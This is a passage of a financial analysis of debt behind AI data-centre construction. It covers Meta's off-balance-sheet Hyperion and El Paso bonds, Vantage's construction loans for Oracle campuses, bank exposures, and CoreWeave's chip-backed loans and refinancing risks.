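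Meta has good reasons to stay in the buildings it rents. In July 2026 it said it would expand Hyperion to 5 gigawatts at a cost of more than $50 billion, and it will own the expansion alone (Quartz (2026)). If the new buildings share power and networks with the venture's buildings, moving out would be awkward. But if Meta needs less capacity, the rented buildings may be the easiest to give up.

Leaving would rarely be cheap. If Meta left in 2033, with $24.2 billion of debt outstanding and the campus worth $10 billion, it would owe $14.2 billion. The most likely reason to leave is a fall in demand for AI, which would also reduce the value of the campus and of everything else Meta has built. The payment would therefore come at a bad time, although Meta's advertising business would still be bringing in cash.

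### How much of the debt is Meta's

Meta does not include Beignet's bonds in its own debt. Its auditor, EY, accepted this but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning an issue that requires especially difficult judgement, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026).

S&P also leaves the bonds out when it assesses Meta. IFR reported in a separate article that S&P thinks the site's importance would normally be a reason to count the debt, but that Meta's freedom to leave is enough to justify excluding it. S&P gives the guarantee a value of zero.

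That is hard to reconcile with the A+ rating, which depends on Meta's support. If Meta stays, its rent repays the bonds, and if it leaves, its guarantee covers the shortfall. A lender to Meta should therefore count either the rent or the guarantee among Meta's obligations. Moody's takes a stricter view, and its analysts warned that a large volume of leases reduces a company's flexibility, especially if the industry changes quickly.

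Meta pays for the arrangement through its rent. findvalue23 compares Hyperion's 6.58% rate with the 5.44% yield on Meta's own bonds due in 2053 and estimates the extra cost at about $6.5 billion over 24 years, assuming the debt stays at $27 billion throughout. On the illustrative schedule, the extra cost is about $4.4 billion over the 20 years of the lease, plus roughly $1 billion during construction. In return, Meta keeps $27.3 billion off its balance sheet and has the option to leave.

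### Later deals and a yield above 7%

Meta repeated the structure in July 2026 with BlackRock, whose funds took 80% of the El Paso venture. Their special-purpose vehicle, Sopaipilla Investor, sold $12.55 billion of bonds at a yield of 7.534%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026). Like Hyperion's, the bonds amortise, with the last payment due in November 2048, according to Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026).

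| | Hyperion, October 2025 | El Paso, July 2026 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury yield (implied) | 4.331% | 4.659% | 0.328 |
| Credit spread | 2.250 points | 2.875 points | 0.625 |
| Yield on the bonds | 6.581% | 7.534% | 0.953 |

About two-thirds of the increase came from the credit spread. On $12.55 billion, the extra 0.953 percentage points cost $120 million in the first full year, which Meta will presumably pay through its rent. With the 10-year Treasury yield near 5% in early December, the same spread would mean a yield of about 7.9%.

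The wider spread probably has more to do with the number of bonds on sale than with Meta's finances. Gambale and Barbuscia (2026) reported in *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* that technology companies had been selling very large amounts of debt, and that Alphabet raised its spending forecast in the week the sale began. Orders reached $20 billion, 1.6 times the amount on offer, while the average bond sale in 2026 had drawn almost four times.

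After the bonds began trading, however, buyers accepted a spread of about 2.6 points, which suggests that the original spread was higher than necessary. The sale shows that a project with Meta's backing could still raise $12.55 billion in a weak market if it paid investors enough.

Higher yields have also hurt investors who bought the Hyperion bonds. The bonds gained about 10% soon after the sale, according to findvalue23. By July 2026 they yielded roughly 7.1%, about 0.4 percentage points less than the new El Paso bonds, which implies a price around 5% below face value.

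Lenders tightened the price more than the terms, since El Paso's structure is almost the same as Hyperion's. They did get a second credit rating, with Fitch expecting to rate the bonds AA- alongside S&P's preliminary A+, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*.

According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on Hyperion, the bonds across the market with ratings closest to their tenants' have the firmest leases. In these leases, rent starts on a fixed date whether or not the building is ready, and the lease runs until the bonds mature. The tenant or its parent also guarantees either the rent or the building's value. Hyperion's lease lasts until its bonds mature only if Meta keeps renewing it, so bondholders need the guarantee of the building's value more than they would with a 20-year lease.

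Clifford Chance also puts the $14 billion deal for Oracle's Michigan campus in this group. Oracle's parent company guarantees the leases there, which are triple-net, meaning that the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. The rating agency KBRA (2026) gave the deal's bonds a preliminary rating of BBB, several steps below Hyperion's A+. Strong lease terms can bring a bond's rating up to the tenant's but not above it, so investors in the Michigan bonds are exposed to Oracle's credit risk, as holders of its ordinary bonds are.

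The Michigan bonds come to about $14.4 million per megawatt of capacity, compared with $13.2 million at Hyperion and $13.1 million at El Paso, so lenders did not require the Michigan project to borrow less per megawatt even though its tenant is weaker.

### The $3 trillion outside the debt figures

Meta's commitment to Hyperion is one of many that do not count as debt. Lichtenberg reported that the Federal Reserve found more than $1 trillion of leases that seven large technology companies had signed but not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for an agreed quantity of a product, such as electricity or chips, even if the buyer does not use it. 樊 notes that some of the guarantees cover chips that smaller companies have pledged to lenders.

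Leases have grown quickly. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites a Moody's count showing that the five largest hyperscalers had $662 billion of leases not yet begun at the end of 2025. The Fed's total for mid-2026 is about 50% higher, though it also includes Nvidia and Broadcom.

The Fed's $3 trillion and the seven companies' expected debt of $800 billion add up to $3.8 trillion. Morningstar reported that the Bank of England's total for hyperscalers' debts and commitments is close to that, at more than $4 trillion, although the two central banks count different companies.

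The Fed warns that its off-balance-sheet totals are "not directly comparable" with debt. One reason is that they add up future payments without discounting them, even though a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. Hyperion's debt is $27.3 billion, but the payments that retire it add up to about $50 billion over 20 years because they include interest. The same obligation would therefore look almost twice as large in a table of lease commitments as in a table of debt.

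If the $1 trillion of leases starts in two years and the companies pay it evenly over the following 15, it is worth about $580 billion today at a 6% discount rate. A higher discount rate would reduce that value but not the rent the companies owe.

The figure for guarantees is the most the companies could owe. Fed Governor Michael Barr called the total a "potential maximum nominal value", and Meta would owe the full $13 billion for El Paso only if the one-gigawatt campus there became worthless. Take-or-pay contracts are different because the buyer gets something for its money. Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase commitments would make up about a third of the Fed's $2 trillion if the Fed counts them all.

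Adding the totals to other measures of AI debt can count the same money twice, because Beignet's bonds are part of the market's outstanding debt and Meta's guarantee covers the same bonds. The totals can also be too low. A four-year lease adds only four years of rent, so Hyperion's lease would add a little over $10 billion even if Meta stayed for 20 years and paid more than $50 billion.

Barr is less worried about direct losses than these totals might suggest, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital (EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026)). He worries more that complicated financing makes it hard to tell who will bear a loss, which can make a sell-off worse. A guarantee would also pass losses back to the company that gave it when its other AI investments were also losing value.

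The yearly payment is more useful than the total for judging refinancing risk. Spread over 15 years, $1 trillion of leases costs the seven companies about $67 billion a year, or roughly 8% of the operating cash flow that forecasts imply for the five largest hyperscalers in 2027. Oracle has signed about a quarter of those leases, and its rent of about $15 billion a year is almost half of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026.

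## Data centres built for Oracle in Texas and Wisconsin: construction loans that must be replaced

Vantage Data Centers, a private developer, has borrowed about $38 billion from banks to build two campuses that Oracle will rent, one in Texas and one in Wisconsin. The loans last four years, or six if Vantage uses every extension, whereas the bonds Meta's partner used to finance Hyperion run until 2049. Before the loans fall due, Vantage has to raise take-out financing, the long-term debt that repays a construction loan once a building is finished and leased. OpenAI will use both campuses as part of Stargate, its $500 billion building programme with Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

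### The terms of the loans

The package consists of two loans, $23.25 billion for the Texas campus and $14.75 billion for the Wisconsin one, according to Amodeo, in *Record US$38b debt sale nears for Oracle-tied data centres*. JPMorgan Chase and the Japanese bank MUFG led the lending, and Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Sumitomo Mitsui took portions of the debt. Several banks had committed to the Texas loan by early September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025).

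Amodeo reported the expected terms in late October, days before the wider sale. Each loan would run for four years, with two options to extend by a year, and would charge interest about 2.5 percentage points above a floating benchmark. An investor told Octus, a credit news service, that the loans had the same maturity. They should fall due in late 2029, or in late 2031 if both extensions are used. With the benchmark at about 4%, Vantage would pay 6.5%, or $2.5 billion a year once it had drawn all the money. It pays only interest during construction and starts to repay principal when the campuses open.

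The $38 billion is about two and a half times what Alphabet has to repay before 2030. Alphabet can use cash from its search business to repay its debt, while each Vantage campus will have only its rental income.

### From the first drawing to the take-out

A developer spends a construction loan gradually. Suppose a campus costs $10 billion to build and takes two years.

1. **Equity.** The owners spend their own money first, here $1.2 billion.
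2. **Drawings.** The developer sends the banks its bills each month. An engineer working for the banks checks the progress on site, and the banks then release the money. Over two years they lend the other $8.8 billion.
3. **Interest.** An unfinished building earns nothing, so the banks add the interest to the loan. At 6.5%, the developer owes $9.37 billion when construction ends, of which $0.57 billion is interest.
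4. **Completion tests.** Engineers check that the power and cooling systems can carry the agreed load, and the tenant accepts the building.
5. **First rent.** The developer uses the rent to pay interest and begins to repay principal.
6. **Take-out.** Long-term lenders provide new debt, and the developer uses it to repay the banks.

Long-term lenders base the size of a loan on the rent. If the campus earns $1.2 billion a year after running costs and lenders want a debt service coverage ratio of 1.2, the campus can afford payments of $1 billion a year. Over a 15-year lease, those payments would repay a loan of $9.40 billion at 6.5%, just enough to pay off the banks. At 7.5% they would repay only $8.83 billion, and the owners would have to find another $0.54 billion, even with the building finished on time and the tenant paying in full.

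Construction loans are the clearest refinancing exposure in AI finance because the developer must replace most of the debt within a few years and has no income until the building opens. How much it can borrow to replace that debt depends on long-term yields and the credit spread lenders charge at the time.

### Where the take-out money would come from

A campus of this size would probably need bonds sold privately to large institutions. The best guide to their interest rate is Oracle's Michigan campus, because its developer, Related Digital, sold long-term bonds at the start instead of taking a short construction loan. According to The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund*, those bonds pay 7.5% and run for 19.5 years, with six years of interest-only payments followed by 13 years of principal repayments. The interest-only years cover construction and the first years of rent.

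Related Digital pays about one percentage point more than the 6.5% on Vantage's loans, which adds about $140 million a year on $14 billion. In return, it has no refinancing deadline in 2029. Its bonds were priced in April 2026, when the 10-year Treasury yield was probably between 4.0% and 4.5%, so their spread over Treasuries was about 3.0 to 3.5 points. With Treasury yields near 5%, the same spread would mean a rate of 8.0% to 8.5%.

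The Michigan sale also took months of stop-and-start negotiations, and PIMCO bought about $10 billion of the $14 billion in debt, according to The Star's *Oracle's US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026). Vantage's Texas loan alone is two-thirds larger than that sale. To replace the loan with bonds, Vantage would need PIMCO to buy a similar amount again or find large buyers who took little of the Michigan debt.

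The market as a whole is big enough to absorb Vantage's $38 billion. JPMorgan expects investment-grade lenders to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centres over the next five years, with another $350 billion from high-yield bonds and leveraged loans, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* (September 2026, in Chinese). Vantage's share would be less than 2% of the investment-grade figure. The difficulty is finding lenders that can still take on more exposure to Oracle. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that some lenders were avoiding projects with Oracle as the tenant, according to Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge*.

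The developer can also refinance through securitisation, by moving finished, leased buildings into a special-purpose vehicle that sells several classes of notes backed by the rent. Suppose it sells $700 million of senior notes, $200 million of middle-ranking notes and $100 million of junior notes. If the tenant leaves and the buildings sell for $850 million, the junior investors lose everything, the middle group loses $50 million and the senior investors are repaid in full. Cautious investors can therefore buy the senior notes even if lending the full $1 billion would be too risky for them.

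Securitisation works best with many buildings and many tenants, because the pool then loses only part of its rent if one tenant fails. A campus let entirely to Oracle doesn't offer that protection. Data-centre securitisations have also usually raised between a few hundred million dollars and a few billion, so Vantage would need a long series of them to replace the construction loans.

A securitisation may not end the refinancing risk either. The notes often have a legal maturity decades away, but investors expect repayment after about five years. If the developer hasn't repaid them by then, the interest rate typically rises and spare rent goes towards principal. If Vantage sold notes in 2029, it could therefore need to refinance again in about 2034.

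### What a delay costs

A construction delay, like a higher interest rate, reduces the money available to repay the banks. In the $10 billion example, a year's delay after the developer has drawn the whole loan adds another $0.63 billion of interest. The table assumes that the lease still runs for 15 years from the day the building opens and that the interest rate on the construction loan stays at 6.5%.

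| Outcome | Owed to the banks | Long-term debt the rent supports | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, take-out at 6.5% | $9.37bn | $9.40bn | None |
| On time, take-out at 7.5% | $9.37bn | $8.83bn | $0.54bn |
| One year late, take-out at 6.5% | $10.00bn | $9.40bn | $0.60bn |
| One year late, take-out at 7.5% | $10.00bn | $8.83bn | $1.17bn |

If both problems occur, the shortfall is almost as large as the $1.2 billion the owners originally invested. Covering it would nearly double their investment without adding anything to the campus.

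Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how such a delay might begin. About 20 banks agreed to lend roughly $18 billion for the site, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). On 10 September Oracle described the project as "definitely on track". It has since sent the developer a force majeure notice, according to Ehsan's *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (2026). Such a notice invokes a clause that can excuse or postpone a party's obligations after events outside its control.

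If the notice allows Oracle to start paying rent later, interest will keep building up in the meantime, at about $98 million a month on a fully drawn $18 billion at 6.5%. The lease determines who pays it. If rent begins only when the tenant accepts the building, the landlord has to cover the interest. Meta owes full rent on Hyperion even if the buildings are late, so a delay there does much less harm to lenders.

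Delays also leave less time to collect rent before the loan matures. In December 2025 Fortune (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that Oracle had pushed back some of its American data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. A campus that opens at the end of 2027 will have collected about two years of rent when a loan like Vantage's first matures, and one that opens a year later will have collected about one. Vantage could extend its loan, but that would not lock in the rate at which it eventually refinances.

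Electricity could also cause delays. In July Oracle said it might have to post $7 billion of collateral to guarantee the Wisconsin site's power supply, according to *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (Stan, 2026). Posting it all in cash would use about a fifth of the cash Oracle held at the end of August.

Politics can also stop a site before it opens. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026) reports that local opposition has not slowed lending by the largest American banks, but has made them rethink how they manage the risk.

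### Selling the loans on

The banks that arrange a large construction loan usually plan to keep only part of it and sell the rest to other lenders. JPMorgan and MUFG spent more than six months selling the Vantage loans, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt*. They eventually sold nearly all of them. AllMind's *JPMorgan, MUFG near completion of Oracle's $38 billion data center loan* put the unsold part at less than $1 billion. A person familiar with the sale called it successful overall but acknowledged that interest had diminished, according to Briefly's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*.

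Many of the buyers in a sale like this are themselves banks, so the $37 billion has not necessarily left the banking system. Some banks tried to sell at a discount to buyers outside the banking industry, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, but no price for these loans has become public. The arrangers also offered extra fees, according to Vested Finance's investor forum post *Oracle's $38 Billion AI Debt Deal Signals the Next Phase*. Such a fee works like a discount, because a lender who receives $1 million for joining a $100 million loan has in effect paid 99 cents on the dollar.

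The nearest public price is for the New Mexico loan. In September 2026 banks were quoting it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 高, and the sale had stalled, leaving them with more Oracle-related debt than they had planned to hold. At those prices the $18 billion loan was worth $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion less than its face value, an average loss of $80 million to $100 million for each of the 20 or so banks, which banks of that size can absorb.

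The discount matters more to the next borrower. Assuming the New Mexico loan has the same margin and maturity as Vantage's, a buyer at 90 cents on the dollar would earn about 10% a year if the developer repaid the loan in 2029 and about 9% if the developer used both extensions. As with Oracle's bonds, a new loan would have to yield close to that.

In November, the Dutch bank ING reportedly put about $500 million of data-centre loans up for auction, which was another test of what buyers would pay for this debt. Some of the loans were tied to Vantage, and a $25 million piece was tied to the New Mexico site. Ehsan points out that a bank may sell good loans to reduce its exposure to one industry, and nobody had said that any of these were impaired.

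### What the banks hold

The largest American bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI and its financing, according to the Federal Reserve's November report. The total covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities, according to EconoTimes. It therefore combines lending to Microsoft with much riskier lending to a developer with one unfinished campus. It also excludes part of the Vantage debt, because four of the seven banks Amodeo names are Japanese or French.

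In late 2025, large banks had committed about $450 billion in business loans to AI-related companies, of which borrowers had drawn only $150 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. As construction continues, borrowers will draw more of the remaining $300 billion, so outstanding loans will rise, possibly for years, even if the banks make no new commitments.

The deals are also larger than earlier ones. The Chicago Fed cites an estimate that banks lent $14.9 billion for data centres in the year to September 2025. The Vantage package alone is two and a half times that amount.

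Several banks have reached their internal limits on lending to a single company. They can make room for more lending by buying credit default swaps or through a significant risk transfer, in which the bank keeps the loan but pays an investor to cover part of any loss. For example, a bank with $1 billion of construction loans might pay a credit fund $10 million a year to cover the first $100 million of losses. Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital thinks data-centre loans are riskier than those in a typical deal of this kind, because there are few operators and a construction project can fail or run far over budget.

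Banks have also offered stakes in Oracle-backed construction loans to private credit funds that specialise in property, according to PERE Credit's *Real estate private credit gets its chance*. Selling the stakes moves risk off the banks' books, but it may use up money that Vantage will want later, because a fund that has reached its limit on Oracle exposure by buying construction loans in 2026 can't provide much take-out debt in 2029.

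The Fed describes the banking system as sound and resilient, and its annual stress test covers these exposures. But in a New York Fed survey of 23 market contacts in September and October, 87% named AI among the leading possible shocks to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring.

### The lenders' reply

Lenders point out that Oracle agreed to rent these campuses before the banks released most of the money. Unlike a speculative office developer, Vantage already has a tenant, and Oracle's data-centre leases usually run for 15 to 19 years. A long-term lender in 2029 should therefore be able to count on more than a decade of rent. That rent depends on Oracle's ability to pay, and its credit has weakened since the banks agreed to lend.

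Lenders also rely on the owners' equity, which takes the first loss. The investment firms Silver Lake and DigitalBridge committed $3 billion to the Texas campus, according to Capital Brief's *JP Morgan and MUFG to lead US$22b data centre financing deal*. That is about 11% of the combined equity and debt, which leaves little room for a long delay followed by an expensive replacement loan. Callanan and Seligson (2025), in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*, describe a borrower who wanted a loan of 150% of the construction cost. A lender can justify this if the finished and leased building is worth far more than it cost, but the owner then has no money of its own at risk.

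Vantage can also hedge with interest-rate swaps, and one that starts in 2029 could fix part of its long-term rate in advance. No swap would cover the credit spread, which made up about two-fifths or more of the Michigan bonds' 7.5% rate.

A finished campus with a paying tenant also gives the banks a reason to wait. In the $10 billion example, the annual rent of $1.2 billion is about twice the interest on the construction loan. If the benchmark rose by two points and the developer had no hedge, interest would still be only $0.8 billion a year. If nobody offered take-out debt on acceptable terms, the banks could extend the loan beyond 2031 and collect more interest, with spare rent gradually paying down the loan.

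Extending the loans would be much harder if no rent were coming in because the campus was unfinished or Oracle had stopped paying. Even a successful extension would leave the banks that expected their $38 billion back in 2029 with less to lend to other builders.

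## CoreWeave: loans secured on chips and customer contracts

CoreWeave rents Nvidia chips to AI developers and pays for them with equipment loans and bonds, which carry very different refinancing risk. It pays down the equipment loans as customers pay for computing power, whereas Vantage must find new lenders to repay its construction loans. CoreWeave's bond balance does not fall in this way, and investors now want a yield of about 16% to hold the bonds. The company's debt, including leases, had reached $66.2 billion by its third-quarter accounts, up from $10.6 billion at the end of 2024, according to *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026).

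### What CoreWeave owes

Excluding leases, CoreWeave has $47.5 billion of debt to repay. About $17.6 billion of that is in delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), which a borrower arranges in advance and draws in stages as it buys equipment. CoreWeave numbers its DDTLs. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compiled the end-of-September loan balances from the company's quarterly filing.

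| Debt | Owed | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 | $6.4bn | Floating rate; quarterly repayments |
| DDTL 3.0 | $2.3bn | Benchmark plus 4 points; monthly repayments since April 2026 |
| DDTL 4.0 | $4.6bn | Benchmark plus 2.25 points; monthly repayments start by mid-2027 |
| DDTL 5.0 | $2.7bn | Floating rate; monthly repayments from November 2026 |
| DDTL 5.5 | $1.6bn | Floating rate; monthly repayments from February 2027 |
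| Vendor financing | $6.9bn | Suppliers let CoreWeave pay later; the parent company is liable |
| Revolving credit line | $1.2bn | Drawn and repaid as needed |
| High-yield notes | $4.6bn | Fixed 9.0% and 9.75%; due in one sum in 2031 |
| Convertible notes | $4.0bn | Fixed 1.75%; due in one sum in 2032 |
| Convertible notes | $4.2bn | Due in one sum in 2033 |
| Other notes and borrowings | $9.0bn | The remainder of the $47.5bn |

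CoreWeave sold the 9.0% notes in 2025. It added the 9.75% notes and the 1.75% convertible notes in April 2026 (CoreWeave, 2026). Convertible notes pay little interest because holders can exchange them for shares if the share price rises far enough.

CoreWeave's interest expense is larger than its operating income and is growing quickly. The second-quarter figures below come from CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026), and the third-quarter revenue and interest figures come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

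| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating income | Net interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.08bn | -$0.14bn | $0.54bn |
| Second | $2.58bn | -$0.05bn | $0.64bn |
| Third | $3.66bn | $0.38bn (adjusted) | $0.85bn |
| Fourth, company forecast | $4.7bn to $5.0bn | | $1.05bn to $1.15bn |

The third-quarter operating income is an adjusted figure, which makes it look better than the other two, but it still covered only 45% of the interest. CoreWeave can still pay its interest in cash because depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, reduces profit without using cash. In the first quarter, CoreWeave deducted $1.1 billion of depreciation and amortisation, mostly on servers and networking equipment. But it bought much of that equipment with borrowed money, so it needs the cash to repay the loans.

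CoreWeave's capital spending far exceeds the cash its business brings in. It plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, and in the third quarter its cash flow fell $7.5 billion short of its spending. Customers paid $2.1 billion in advance that quarter, and without those payments operating cash flow would have been negative (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

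### How a delayed-draw term loan works

Suppose a customer wants $1 billion of chips for five years and agrees to pay $400 million a year.

1. **Subsidiary.** CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to own the chips and the customer contract, and pledges both to the lenders.
2. **Drawing.** The subsidiary borrows as the equipment arrives, up to 80% of the cost, or $800 million at 8%. The parent company pays the other $200 million.
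3. **Collection.** The customer pays its $400 million a year into the subsidiary's own account.
4. **Debt service.** The lenders take $200 million a year from that account in interest and principal.
5. **Remainder.** The parent gets what is left. After spending $120 million on power, rent and staff, it keeps $80 million.

The subsidiary finishes repaying the loan by the end of the fifth year, so it never has to refinance, and it still owns the chips. A rise in interest rates would also do limited harm. If the floating rate went from 8% to 10% on the day the loan began, the yearly payment would rise to $211 million and the parent would keep $69 million.

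The loans CoreWeave had at the start of 2026 have followed this pattern. The three oldest fell from $7.5 billion to $6.4 billion between June and September. Without interest-rate swaps, a rise of one percentage point in the short-term benchmark would cost CoreWeave $176 million a year on the $17.6 billion.

CoreWeave had about $5.3 billion left to draw on its three newest delayed-draw loans at the end of September, but it could not use that money to repay other debts, such as bonds, because lenders release it only against new equipment.

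### How the loans differ

Chip-backed lending on this scale is recent. In early 2023, executives at Blackstone, the private investment firm, were still debating whether to lend billions of dollars to a little-known data-centre developer, according to The Information's *How CoreWeave’s Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning*. Early lenders charged high interest rates for the risk. The rate on part of DDTL 2.0 is 13 percentage points above the benchmark, or about 17% when the benchmark is 4%. The rate on DDTL 4.0, signed in March 2026, is about 6.25%.

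Lenders accepted that low rate because of the customer. Moody's rated DDTL 4.0 A3 and DBRS rated it A (low), the first investment-grade ratings for a loan secured on AI computing equipment and a customer contract, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). CoreWeave redacts the name, but press reports identify the customer as Meta. With limited exceptions, the parent company does not guarantee this loan.

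The parent company does guarantee nearly all the others, so it has to make up the difference if a customer contract brings in too little to cover the debt. The only other exception is one of the two borrowers under DDTL 3.0, the loan that pays for equipment serving OpenAI.

The older loans also have stricter repayment rules. Under DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, CoreWeave must repay enough each quarter to pass two tests:

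- Expected income from the contracts must be at least 1.4 times the interest and principal still to come.
- The loan must stay below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost.

Lenders get their money back faster when the customer contracts are shorter than the loan. CoreWeave repaid $1.8 billion of DDTL 2.0 in the first half of 2026 for this reason.

Each of the four newer loans follows a percentage schedule fixed at signing. CoreWeave leaves those schedules out of its public filings, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the loans ends with a large final payment that the company would need to refinance.

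### When the debt falls due

CoreWeave has $10.97 billion of principal due in 2027. In June, the amount due that year was $6.18 billion. In October, *What the Price Believes* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted another $14.6 billion maturing in 2031 and 2032.

| When due | Principal |
|---|---|
| 2027 | $11.0bn |
| 2031 and 2032 | $14.6bn |
| 2033 | At least $4.2bn |
| All other dates, mostly late 2026 and 2028 to 2030 | About $17.7bn |

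The last row averages roughly $5 billion a year, although new loans will add to it. The 2031 and 2032 total may also have grown since October.

Payments from customer contracts directly repay the delayed-draw loans, but Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the principal due in 2027, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, is other debt. Vendor financing probably makes up much of this debt, since it grew by $2.7 billion in the third quarter.

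By a rough estimate, CoreWeave's 2027 earnings could fall short of its debt payments. Analysts expect revenue of $45.1 billion in 2028, and steady growth from the 2026 forecast would put 2027 at about $24 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had a little under half of its revenue left after running costs and before depreciation. If it had half left in 2027, it would have $12 billion to put toward $11 billion of principal and about $4.4 billion of interest, a debt service coverage ratio of about 0.8 before any new capital spending.

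CoreWeave expects customer payments to close the gap. In November it said it would collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. As with Oracle's prepayments, it won't collect that cash again when it provides the computing power. Prepayments also reduce what CoreWeave can borrow, because the public loan terms subtract money the customer has already paid from a contract's value.

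CoreWeave has ruled out selling more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. It told investors that delayed-draw loans can cover 70% to 100% of the equipment cost on a deal. One analyst still calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, which owns a stake in CoreWeave, says the critics are wrong (Edwards, 2026, *CoreWeave investor explains*).

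The plan leaves the parent company with the costs that are hardest to pay, namely the share of equipment costs that lenders will not cover, interest on its notes, vendor financing and overheads. In the first nine months of 2026 it raised $14.5 billion from unsecured and convertible notes, a source of funding it now intends to do without. In October Cape Fear Advisors estimated that CoreWeave would need $4.5 billion by 2027, beyond the funding it had already arranged, to deliver its signed contracts.

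The parent company's high-yield notes in the table are not due until 2031, but CoreWeave will probably have to refinance them then, because it spends most of the cash that reaches the parent on new equipment. Interest on the 9.0%, 9.75% and 1.75% notes, which total $8.55 billion, is about $0.5 billion a year. At 16%, it would be about $1.4 billion a year.

The convertible notes account for most of that increase. CoreWeave sold shares privately at $109 in April, the month it issued the 1.75% notes, and the shares closed at $39.51 on 20 November. Companies usually set the conversion price above the market price, so the shares would probably have to almost triple before investors would choose them over cash in 2032. Lower Treasury yields would not solve the problem, because about 11 of the 16 percentage points are credit spread.

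Holders of these notes also face a timing problem, because most of the chips CoreWeave owns today will be at or near the end of their accounting lives by 2031. To refinance the notes, the company will need to convince investors that newer equipment, much of which it has not yet paid for, will earn enough to repay them.

### How long AI chips keep their value

CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years. Amazon did the same until January 2025, when it shortened the period to five years for some servers because AI technology was developing faster. Michael Burry, an investor best known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies overstate their profits by using long depreciation periods for chips that Nvidia replaces with new models every two or three years.

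The choice of depreciation schedule makes a large difference to reported profit. If all of CoreWeave's $1.1 billion of first-quarter depreciation was on a six-year schedule, a four-year schedule would have raised it to $1.65 billion and widened the operating loss from $0.14 billion to about $0.7 billion. The company's cash would not have changed. Lenders care more about the rent a chip can earn after its first contract ends.

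Chip rental prices have both fallen and risen. In June 2025 Amazon's cloud business cut the on-demand price of servers with Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, by 44%. That November CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said a customer with more than 10,000 H100s had renewed early at a price within 5% of the original. By August 2026 Intrator was reporting record prices for new chips, and older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier, according to *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026).

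CoreWeave benefits if lenders believe these reports, but the reports are consistent with the wider shortage of computing power in 2026. Customers who cannot get the newest chips will pay for older ones such as the H100, which still does useful work. CoreWeave also says that qualified customers want ten times as much 2027 capacity as it can supply.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the chips have a useful life of six years. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so an operator with a fixed power supply may earn more by replacing a working chip than by keeping it. This matters less while there are customers for every chip, but it would matter a great deal if the industry finished its planned data centres around 2029 and demand had grown more slowly than expected. Prices in 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what an H100 successor bought this year will earn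 in 2030.

The loan in the earlier example shows what a shorter life would mean for lenders.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Book value, six-year life | Book value, four-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $664m | $833m | $750m |
| 2 | $516m | $667m | $500m |
| 3 | $357m | $500m | $250m |
| 4 | $186m | $333m | Nothing |
| 5 | Nothing | $167m | Nothing |

If the chips have a six-year life, they are always worth more than the loan, but with a four-year life they are worth less than the loan from the end of the second year. The lenders lose nothing as long as the customer keeps paying, because the contract payments cover the loan regardless of the chips' resale value.

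DDTL 5.5 gives lenders less of that protection because the loan lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average three (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave described this as a sign of lenders' confidence in demand for chips. If a three-year contract backed the $800 million loan in the example, $357 million would be outstanding when the customer left. CoreWeave would then need $320 million a year from the next customer, 80% of the original price, to cover the loan payments and running costs.

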